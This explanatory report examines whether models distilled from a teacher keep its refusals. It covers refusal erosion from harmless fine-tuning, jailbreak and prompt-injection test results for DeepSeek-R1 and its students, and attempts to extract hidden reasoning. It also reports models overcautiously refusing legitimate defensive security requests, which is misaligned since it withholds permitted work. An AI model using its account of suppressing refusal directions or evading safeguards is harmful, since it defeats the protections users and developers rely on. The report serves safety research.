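# Whether distilled student models inherit a teacher's refusals and safety behavior

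## What distillation copies, and where a model's safeguards sit

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of large language models use it mainly to save money, since a small student can do much of what a large teacher does and costs far less to run. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes distillation as a transfer of skills "with minimal performance loss". The developer of a commercial teacher has usually also trained it to decline certain requests, and the student may or may not learn to decline them too.

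Suppose a teacher model repairs faulty code on request but declines to write an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Someone trains a smaller model on fifty thousand of its repairs. None of the requests in this training data asks for an exploit, so the data contains no refusals. The student will probably get better at repairing code, and some of what it learns, such as how to spot a memory error, is also useful to an attacker. If a user asks the student for an exploit, it may write one. It may also decline, either because it already did so before this training or because it picked up some of the teacher's caution from the repairs.

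The Frontier Model Forum asserts in a brief that distilled models keep strong coding abilities but learn little, if any, of their source models' safety training. It offers no measurements to support this. The Forum is particularly concerned with adversarial distillation, which is distillation without the permission of the teacher's developer.

One real example of such a pair is *SWE-agent-LM-32B*, a coding model trained on recorded runs of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its teacher. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares 284 of the teacher's runs with 498 of the student's on a set of real software bugs. The student used the teacher's full range of actions but concentrated its choices on fewer of them. Its successful runs shared only slightly more of the teacher's patterns of tool use than its failed runs did (0.204 compared with 0.193). These measurements cover working habits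 and don't show what the student would refuse to do.

A student's safety behavior depends a good deal on the starting model, which is the student before distillation. The starting model may be a raw pretrained model, which has learned to continue text but hasn't been trained to refuse anything, so it has no refusals to lose in distillation. Or it may be a model that its developer has already trained to hold conversations and turn down harmful requests.

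### What the student receives

In response distillation, the student receives only written answers from the teacher and learns to predict them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Anyone who can put questions to a model can therefore use it as a teacher.

Logit distillation uses more. Before a language model writes a token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the student learns to match that whole set of probabilities. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the standard loss at each position as

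loss = −Σₐ q(a) log π(a)

where q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, π(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over a vocabulary that both models share. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. Suppose that after a borderline security question the teacher gives 60% to a token that opens an answer and 40% to one that opens a refusal. A single written answer shows one of the two outcomes, while the probabilities show how close the decision was.

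With enough samples, a student trained on the teacher's text should learn the same behavior as one trained on the teacher's probabilities. Lu (2025) notes in *On-Policy Distillation* that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of those probabilities and leads to the same objective. But real training sets are finite and may contain hardly any examples of a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. The experiments in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) support this for artificial refusals. The teachers had a planted habit of refusing when a trigger appeared in the prompt, which they did almost every time. Students trained on sampled text picked up little of this habit, while students trained on probabilities could pick up substantially more. A result from one kind of distillation therefore may not hold for another.

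Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can train the student on the teacher's reasoning traces as well as its answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for the smaller models it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Traces contain information that the final answer leaves out, which may include the teacher's deliberation over whether to help at all. A code repair alone would not show that deliberation.

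In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher scores it, usually token by token, according to the probability the teacher assigns to each token. Lu compares the older methods to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. On-policy distillation is more like having a strong player grade the novice's own moves. The gain is largest in long tasks. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from imitation learning in which a learner with a small error rate ε on the expert's own path can accumulate error that grows with εT² over T steps, because each mistake leads into situations the training never covered. A teacher could also mark down a student that has begun to comply with a harmful request, but only if the training prompts include harmful requests, and a developer who wants a cheap coding model has little reason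 to include them.

Outsiders can use only some of these methods on a closed model, whose developer keeps the parameters private and sells access to the answers. Logit distillation doesn't work because it needs probabilities that the developer does not release. *SODA* (2026) points out that standard on-policy methods have the same problem, but there are substitutes that need only the teacher's text. In one, a second model learns to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and the student trains until the second model can no longer tell them apart. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes another, which scores the student's own attempts using feedback drawn from the teacher's written answers.

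Developers generally hide a model's full reasoning trace and show a summary, and people who want the trace try to trick the model into revealing it. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attacks recovered hidden reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time under its original safeguards, and from the later GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time. If OpenAI's own figures are roughly right, an outsider had a fair chance of getting traces from a leading model until recently, but is now limited to answers, summaries and records of tool use. Anyone can download and run an open-weight teacher, so every kind of distillation is possible with one.

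### Where the safeguards sit

A user who asks a commercial model for an exploit can get nothing for several reasons. The model may have been trained to decline, in which case the tendency to refuse is in its weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A classifier, which is separate software that screens requests and answers, may have blocked the exchange. Or the user's account may not be cleared for that sort of work. OpenAI uses all three safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company layers its protections so that others remain if one fails.

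The account checks can be elaborate. Individual researchers in OpenAI's vetted-access program must pass a government ID check and know-your-customer checks and, from September 2026, use a physical security key, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI built to find and exploit software flaws, must by default also come from approved networks. Such restrictions can be short-lived. Two weeks after that release, OpenAI put models with comparable cyber capabilities on general sale, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*.

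Clearing a user for access doesn't remove the refusals trained into a model, and OpenAI's figures suggest that it affects compliance far less than retraining does. In TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of a set of cyber requests, rising to 2.0% with vetted access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which the company trained for the purpose, complied with 95.0%. No outsider has verified these figures.

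Only the teacher's trained refusals could pass to a student. Distillation changes the student's weights so that its outputs resemble the teacher's. It doesn't copy the classifiers and account checks, which run on the developer's servers. These can at most affect the training data, because answers blocked by a filter never reach the person collecting them. A student running on someone's own computer will therefore look more permissive than the teacher's full commercial service, even if it has copied every one of the teacher's refusals. A fair test of inheritance compares the two models' weights with the filters off for both.

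### Three comparisons

"Distillation makes models less safe" can mean that the student is less safe than its teacher, its own starting model, or the same starting model after training on other data. One of these claims can be true while another is false. The figures below are invented. Each is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is safer.

| Model | Raw starting model | Starting model already trained to refuse |
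|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 5% | 5% |
| Starting model | 60% | 8% |
| Student, after training on the teacher's code repairs | 30% | 20% |
| Same starting model, after training on human-written code repairs | 40% | 20% |

With the raw starting model, the student is much safer than it was before training (30% against 60%) but much more permissive than its teacher (30% against 5%). The bottom row shows that human-written repairs would have brought 20 of those 30 points of improvement, and that using this teacher's text accounted for the other 10. With the starting model that already refused, the student ends up less safe than both its teacher and the starting model. Human-written repairs reduced safety by the same amount, so the loss did not come from using this teacher.

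Comparing a student with its teacher matters most to people worried about misuse, because it shows whether a skill has become available with fewer refusals around it. This comparison is poor evidence about causes, since teacher and student usually differ in size, skill and earlier training. Comparing the student with its own base model removes those differences and shows what distillation changed. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) does this for small models distilled from Qwen3.8-27B, using several tests. One of them, XSTest, checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. On that test, no student was worse than its base model by more than the permitted 5 points, and one refused less than its base model did.

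To find out whether the teacher made the difference, experimenters have to hold the starting model fixed and vary the data. *Imprinting* (2026) distils the same students from harm-avoiding and from harm-accepting teachers, then places them in scenarios that press them to use a forbidden tool. The two sets of students differed significantly under all six kinds of pressure. OpenAI used the same design to study skills, starting every run from one pretrained student so that only the training material varied. Without this control, an experimenter could also miss subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data that does not visibly express it.

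### Counting harmful answers

Most of the evidence consists of attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful test prompts that a model answers harmfully. Some tests use plain requests, and others add a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get past the refusal. With thousands of answers to score, researchers usually use an automated judge, which can be a list of refusal phrases, a classifier, or another language model with written instructions.

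The choice of judge can decide the result. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. The researchers then ran eight judges on identical answers. On 1,040 answers from two Llama models under one type of attack, the measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. One judge rated the older model more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%, a gap that was not significant after statistical correction), and another rated the newer one more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%). The human labels, all by a single annotator, showed hardly any difference between the two models. Part of the problem was judge error, such as one classifier flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs.

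A judge's accuracy also varies from one test to another. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, against human labels on 596 answers and found that it caught 97% of the harmful ones, with some false alarms. In the experiment by Wan and colleagues, the same classifier missed 21 of 48. Three small language models also used as judges in the 596-answer test caught between 6% and 65%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) finds that accuracy depends heavily on the combination of attack and model under test. This is a problem for distillation research because teacher and student may write quite differently, so the same judge may not err equally on both.

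Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Wan and colleagues distinguish whether the model did what the request asked from whether its output could cause harm. Their rule for hacking requests counted an answer as a success if it gave steps, even steps that would not work. Under that rule, a weak model that writes broken exploits scores as badly as a capable one that writes working exploits, though only the second is of much use to a criminal. A low refusal rate in a weak model is therefore evidence that it is willing to comply, but little evidence of anything else. Under a stricter rule that counts only output that could do damage, a student that has become better at coding will show a higher attack success rate even if it refuses as often as before. One of the students in *Imprinting* almost never called the forbidden tool, but this could be because it was cautious or because it seldom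 got far enough in the task to need the tool. Claims that a student is dangerous therefore need a test of skill as well as a test of refusals.

### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

Cybersecurity makes the counting harder, because attackers and defenders make the same requests. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which may be a routine check by the codebase's owner or the first step of a break-in.

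Models have been bad at telling defensive security work from attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 prompts that student teams had written while defending live systems in a sanctioned competition, so every request was legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest, and they refused users who said they had authorization more often than users who didn't say so (21.8% against 11.6%). They also refused 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system, which is plainly defensive work. The models date from 2024, and the rates will have changed since. But attack and defence still share vocabulary, and developers now loosen refusals for some customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber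 defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a model built to refuse legitimate security work less often.

A student that answers more security questions than its teacher may be refusing fewer legitimate requests, fewer harmful ones, or both. If the teacher refused 90% of harmful requests and 30% of legitimate ones, most people would consider a student that refuses 88% and 10% an improvement, but not one that refuses 40% and 10%. A test with only harmful prompts would not show the first student's improvement, and a single refusal rate over a mixed set of prompts would not distinguish the two kinds of change.

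## Theory: why refusals can be lost while skills are learned

A student that learns code repair from a teacher sees thousands of repairs and perhaps no refusals. The mathematics of distillation explains why the student gets better at repair, but not what happens to its refusals. That depends on how training for one purpose changes the rest of the model.

### What the training loss covers

During training, an optimizer changes the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For response distillation the loss is

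L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is a training prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and π is the probability the student gives that token after the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum runs over every token of every answer in the training set. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the same loss for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new examples. Response distillation is fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, so findings about fine-tuning are relevant to it.

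Logit distillation sums the single-position loss given earlier, −Σₐ q(a) log π(a), over the same positions. Developers often combine this loss with training on reference answers, as *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) recommended.

Both losses are sums over the prompts in the training set. If the set contains no requests for exploits, no term depends on how the student answers one. Two students could repair code equally well and have the same loss even if one refuses every such request and the other refuses none. This coverage argument implies that the loss does nothing directly to create or preserve refusals, not that they will disappear.

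The teacher's probabilities don't fill this gap. If the teacher has a 2% chance of refusing a harmless request and a 95% chance of refusing a harmful one, logit distillation on the harmless request can pass on the 2% but doesn't use the 95%. The one theoretical exception is a theorem about students that share their teacher's initial weights, which is covered with the experiments on hidden traits.

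### A toy example

Side effects matter because the same weights produce the answers to harmless and harmful prompts. As an illustration with invented numbers, let p be the probability of refusing, and suppose the log-odds of refusing, ln(p / (1 − p)), are b for a harmless prompt and b + w for a harmful one. Here b is a general tendency to refuse, and w is the extra tendency when the request is harmful. Before distillation, b = −4 and w = 7.

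| b | w | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 7 | 95% | 2% |
| −6.5 | 7 | 62% | 0.2% |
| −9 | 7 | 12% | 0.01% |

Training this model on harmless prompts whose answers contain no refusals lowers b but doesn't change w, because the loss on each prompt, ln(1 + eᵇ), falls as b falls and doesn't contain w. When b reaches −6.5, the model refuses only 62% of harmful prompts, even though the training data contained none. A developer who tests only harmless prompts sees unnecessary refusals drop from 2% to 0.2%, which looks like an improvement.

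The slope of the loss with respect to b equals the probability of refusing a harmless prompt, so it shrinks as training goes on. With a constant learning rate, lowering b from −6.5 to −9 takes about twelve times as much training as lowering it from −4 to −6.5. The example therefore predicts that most of the damage comes early.

The theory also predicts less damage if the data keep the teacher's occasional refusals of harmless prompts. A teacher that refuses 2% of these prompts would keep b near −4, either in logit distillation or in response distillation with enough samples. But someone collecting code repairs has good reason to discard the refusals.

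### Refusal inside the model

A real model has billions of weights, and its refusals may not depend on anything as simple as b and w. The best-known evidence that they might is *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless instructions. Strengthening it made the model refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Suppressing it largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and had little effect on its other abilities, so a model could lose its refusals and keep its skills.

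Later work shows that using one number w for every harmful request is too simple. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes two follow-ups from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues found that models represent "this is harmful" separately from "refuse". A model may thus represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The single direction also fits reasoning models less well. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), removing it from them increases harmful compliance but also damages general ability. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds different directions for different categories, with a common core. A student might therefore lose its refusals in one category and keep them in another.

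### Safety training mostly changes the opening words

Refusals also appear to be fragile because safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared chat models with their base models on harmful answers and found that the probabilities they gave differed greatly for the first few tokens but much less after that. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

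The raw models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama-2-7B) and 85.4% (Gemma-7B) of the same instructions. When the researchers started the answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", these rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. Raw models have evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training can succeed just by making the opening likely. Little in the training pushes the model to change more than that, because human writers rarely produce examples that start to help with a crime and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal never gets far enough into a harmful answer for training to correct it there.

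Distillation on harmless data trains these opening positions. Every code repair starts with something other than a refusal, so every example makes a helpful opening more likely. To test whether the first tokens matter, Qi and colleagues limited how far fine-tuning could change the first five tokens. After ordinary fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the limit, it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries were almost as good.

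*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that a standard method of safety training still has less effect deeper into the answer, but that training in stages suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the model's internal signs of harmfulness become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, even though the model keeps writing it.

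### What harmless fine-tuning does to refusals

Several groups have fine-tuned chat models on harmless data and then measured their attack success rates on harmful instructions. Alpaca, in the table below, is a set of general instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model, so training on it is a form of response distillation. LoRA is a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed.

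| Source | Model | Harmless training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2023 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Llama-2-7B-Chat | School maths problems | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Database queries | 1.8% | 2.8% |

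Training consistently weakens refusals, but the size of the effect varies widely. Database queries, the data closest to code repair, did real damage to Llama-2 but almost none to Gemma. Maths problems did little to either, yet *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial losses from the same maths dataset in two newer models, even with LoRA. The 2023 experiments also found that malware was among the categories in which refusals weakened most. Training on Dolly, a set of instructions with answers written by people, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 4.5% to 23.9%, so the damage doesn't require text generated by a model.

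*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effects. Training on only 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training on 5,000 did no further harm (71.2%), which fits the early damage in the toy example. But the training was harsh. It went through the examples five times, with a higher learning rate and smaller batches than the 2023 study, whose own tests had shown that such settings make the damage worse. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, which is close to guessing and too low for any developer to release the model.

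Their LoRA runs are a better guide to distillation in practice. After 100 examples, the attack success rate was 2.4%, lower than at the start. After 5,000, it was 44.8%, while the MMLU score was still 65.3%. In these runs the model did gradually lose much of its refusal behavior while keeping most of its knowledge.

#### Why refusals weaken

Harmless examples that happen to conflict with safety training make the loss of refusals worse, but they aren't necessary for it. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 examples with the least conflict, the attack success rate was still 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

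Inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for a refusal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for a compliant opening grew earlier and ended up stronger. Training on ten refusals afterwards brought the attack success rate back to 0%. This resembles the toy example, in which b falls and w remains.

Distillation can also change the refusal direction itself. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models on harmless instructions. They compared each model's refusal direction before and after using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. With the models' usual chat format, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama, while a plain-text format left the directions almost unchanged. The gap between harmful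 and harmless prompts along the direction also halved in Gemma, from 369 to 176, but barely changed in Llama. A narrower gap is more like a fall in w. Halving w in the toy example, with b still at −4, would cut refusals of harmful prompts from 95% to 38%. This damage is more serious because the model has become worse at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such drift. Even if the first updates avoid the parameters that matter for safety, the curvature of the loss can push later updates into them, and the damage then grows with the fourth power of training time. Safety should therefore degrade slowly at first and then rapidly. Guo's LoRA runs are compatible with this prediction, but the collapse after 100 examples in the full fine-tuning runs is hard to reconcile with it.

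Distillation sometimes barely affects refusals. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models on their own unaltered answers to harmless prompts. The students had attack success rates of 2% and 6%, compared with 1% and 4% for the teachers. A model changes little when it trains on text it would have written anyway, so refusals should be at greater risk when the teacher writes very differently from the starting model, as a much stronger teacher usually does.

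### Forgetting

A more general explanation is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new. New updates overwrite weights that older behaviors, such as refusals, depended on, and without old examples in the data, the training loss doesn't reflect the damage. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as a possible cause in 2023, alongside a conflict between being helpful and being harmless.

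If forgetting alone explained the loss of refusals, other unpractised abilities should fade at a similar rate. Guo and colleagues tested this with Llama models that had received extra training in either science questions or refusals. After training on the same 100 Alpaca examples, the science-trained model's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%, while the attack success rate against the refusal-trained model rose from 0% to 85.7%. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but refusals seem to be much more fragile than knowledge. Forgetting better explains the general decline after 5,000 examples, when MMLU scores also collapsed.

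A related idea is "elasticity", one of the proposed mechanisms listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so a disturbed model tends to move back towards its pretrained behavior. If so, a student would drift towards the pretrained model it came from, rather than lose refusals at random.

### When the data contain refusals

By the same coverage argument, if the training set includes harmful requests that the teacher refused, the student should learn to refuse them just as it learns to repair code, because refusing them reduces the loss. In the toy example, the teacher's behavior on harmless prompts then determines b and its behavior on harmful ones determines b + w, so both b and w are fixed.

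A few refusals should have a large effect. At b = −6.5 and w = 7, one refused harmful prompt raises b about 250 times as much as one ordinary harmless example lowers it, because the model still answers many harmful prompts but refuses almost no harmless ones. This agrees with the recovery after ten refusals, but less well with the 2023 experiments in which Qi and colleagues mixed refusals into the Alpaca data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding refusals helped there, but it didn't restore OpenAI's safety training. The rate of harmful answers was 31.8% without refusals, 21.8% with 250 and 22.1% with 1,000, compared with 5.5% for the original model.

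*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) applies the coverage argument to repairing a model that has lost its refusals. The student copies the original safe model on harmful prompts and the specialized model on task prompts, so neither teacher has to be both safe and skilled.

Reasoning traces could teach refusals less directly. Suppose a teacher briefly checks whether a coding request is allowed, decides that it is, and completes it. A student trained on thousands of such traces may learn to make the same check, and might then refuse a harmful request that the data never covered. Or it might learn only the wording of the check. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the decision to refuse some prompts depended on the first sentence of the reasoning. The paper suggests that distillation may copy the form of deliberation without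 its full function.

There is also evidence that copying a teacher's safe behavior can make a student less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) distilled safety answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, and the resulting students were easier to jailbreak. One explanation it offers is that students magnify small flaws in a teacher's refusals.

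### What each account predicts

The starting model matters in all of these accounts.

| Account | Raw starting model | Starting model already trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data, with no side effects | Refuses about as rarely as before | Refuses about as often as before |
| Harmless data, with a falling b | Changes little, as it has few refusals to lose | Refuses less, and a few added refusals largely repair the damage |
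| Harmless data, with forgetting | Changes little in its refusals | Refuses less as training goes on, and loses other unpractised skills too |
| Data with refusals or reasoning about policy | Begins to refuse requests like those in the data | Moves towards the teacher's refusal rate |

Under the last entry, a student can become less safe by copying its teacher faithfully, if the teacher refuses less than the starting model did. If the starting model is a raw model, its attack success rate may also rise simply because it has become better at answering questions, which raw models often fail to do properly.

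All three accounts of harmless data predict that human-written answers without refusals should have much the same effect as a teacher's, if both differ from the starting model's own answers by a similar amount. If a raw model trained on a cautious teacher's code repairs refused far more than the same model trained on human repairs, none of the three could explain it, and the teacher's repairs would have to contain some trace of its caution.

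## Safety tests of published distilled models

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (R1) and six smaller models distilled from it. Anyone can download all seven. They are old by now, but they are a useful check on the theory because DeepSeek published how it trained them and several groups have tested them independently.

### How DeepSeek made the R1 students

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the students learned from 804,745 examples. About half were maths problems and a quarter were coding tasks. Most of the rest were general requests, such as writing and factual questions. DeepSeek used ordinary supervised training, with two or three passes through the data, and did no further training. This is response distillation on reasoning traces and answers.

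DeepSeek trained R1 on the same examples as the students, then added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a reward strengthens the good ones. This stage included 12,000 questions meant to make R1 less harmful. Neither the students nor the earlier version of R1 that wrote their reasoning examples, about 600,000 of them, went through it. The students' actual teacher was therefore probably less cautious than the R1 that outsiders have tested.

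For each reasoning problem, DeepSeek sampled several traces and kept only those with correct answers. A refusal is never the correct answer to a maths problem, so this step would have removed any needless refusals. In the toy example, such refusals keep a model's general tendency to refuse from falling. The other examples, about 200,000, came partly from the training data of DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper lists writing, translation and program repair among the subjects of these examples but doesn't mention refusals.

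Five of the six students started as base models. Four were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and one was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The largest student, with 70 billion parameters, started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been trained to refuse. It is therefore the only student for which a before-and-after comparison can show whether distillation eroded existing safety training.

### How safe R1 itself is

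DeepSeek tested R1 on 1,120 risky questions in Chinese and English and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. Without any outside filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of the questions and refused 5.6%. It answered the rest with suitable cautions. For questions about illegal activity, a category that includes cybercrime, the unsafe rate was 28.9%.

DeepSeek's service adds an external control. A keyword list flags suspicious conversations, and DeepSeek-V3 then reviews them and can have an answer withdrawn. The table gives the share of unsafe answers with and without it. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined the same questions with wording from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates.

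| Model | Plain questions | With jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with external control | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with external control | 5.3% | 2.3% |

Almost all of R1's protection against jailbreaks was in the external control, which someone who downloads R1 doesn't get and a student can't inherit.

DeepSeek also ran HarmBench, and R1 scored 35.0 out of 100 for safety without the control and 89.3 with it. The score without the control rose to 58.0 when the judge saw only the final answers, so a good deal of the unsafe material was in the reasoning traces. DeepSeek attributes part of the poor result to copyright questions, because R1 wrote out song lyrics when asked.

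The most widely reported outside test also used HarmBench. Robust Intelligence, a Cisco subsidiary, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 of HarmBench's harmful prompts on the full R1, and all 50 succeeded, according to Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The true success rate for prompts of this kind is therefore probably above 93%. Zhang and colleagues give no breakdown for malware or exploits and don't say who or what judged the answers.

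They also summarize a report by Enkrypt AI, which found R1 prone to bias, harmful content and unsafe code. "Unsafe code" here may mean code with security holes, which is a different problem from agreeing to write malware. Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs reached similar conclusions about R1. All of these companies, including Cisco, sell AI security products or services, and Enkrypt has published its own safety-trained version of R1, so they could benefit from alarming results. But DeepSeek's own figure of 85.9% under jailbreaks is nearly as bad as Cisco's. US government testers and several academic groups have also examined DeepSeek models.

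The academic results for full R1 range from very good to very bad, mostly because the questions differ.

- Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, gave R1 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, one for each technique in MITRE's standard catalogue of attack methods. R1 gave at least some useful information in 92.6% of cases, against 19.1% for OpenAI's o3-mini.
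- Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeChain*, used 310 plain requests from StrongReject, a general safety benchmark, and counted 15.3% of R1's responses as unsafe.
- In Zhang and colleagues' test, which concentrates on subjects such as discrimination and political values, R1 gave no harmful answers at all and refused 67.6% of risky questions.

R1 thus had moderate safeguards against plain harmful requests in general, few against jailbreaks, and hardly any against requests for help with cyberattacks. A student could have copied R1 perfectly and still have refused almost no cyberattack requests.

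### The students compared with R1

Jiang and colleagues tested all six students and R1 in the same way. They used Llama-Guard, a safety classifier that had matched human labels on 88.2% of 272 trial responses, to rate each trace and answer together. The table converts their safety rates into shares of unsafe responses, so lower is safer.

| Model | Starting model | StrongReject (plain requests) | WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) |
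|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5B | Raw | 80.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen student, 7B | Raw | 63.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama student, 8B | Raw | 53.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen student, 14B | Raw | 57.2% | 45.2% |
| Qwen student, 32B | Raw | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| Llama student, 70B | Already trained to refuse | 44.7% | 32.8% |
| R1, 671B | Raw | 15.3% | 37.2% |

The two tests use different requests, so their columns can't be compared. The students' unsafe rates on plain requests were roughly three to five times R1's. The gap was much smaller on jailbreaks, where the 70B student did slightly better than R1, by 11 prompts out of 250.

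R1's extra training stage is a likely reason for the gap on plain requests, because it was the main difference in training between R1 and the five students that started from raw models. Size is another likely reason, since larger students were generally safer and R1 is by far the largest model in the table. But a model with 32 billion parameters can be much safer than these students were. Jiang and colleagues also tested QwQ, a reasoning model that the Qwen team built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and only 2.9% of its responses to the plain requests were unsafe. The figure was 48.6% for Sky-T1, which another developer built on the same starting model. Reasoning models of the same size and origin can therefore differ widely in safety, depending on what their developers do to the starting model.

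In the Chinese-language tests, R1 also refused more of the plain risky questions (67.6%) than its students did (55% to 63%). The students gave harmful answers to between 0.9% and 7.1% of these questions.

### The 70B student compared with its starting model

Zhou and colleagues tested the 70B student, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and R1 side by side, again with GPT-4o as the main judge. Cisco part-funded the work, and some of the researchers work there. Most of their tests concern cybersecurity:

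- In the code tests, the model can run programs, and the requests try to make it do something malicious, such as breaking out of its isolated environment.
- In the phishing test, the model has to deceive a second model playing the victim, and any attempt counts as a failure.
- Prompt injection means hiding instructions in the model's input to override what it is supposed to do.

The table again gives rates of harmful or successful attacks, so lower is safer.

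| Test | Number of cases | Llama (starting model) | Student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company and government safety rules | 5,694 | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Cyberattack requests | 377 | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Malicious use of a code interpreter | 500 | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
| Phishing | 200 | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
| Prompt injection | 251 | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

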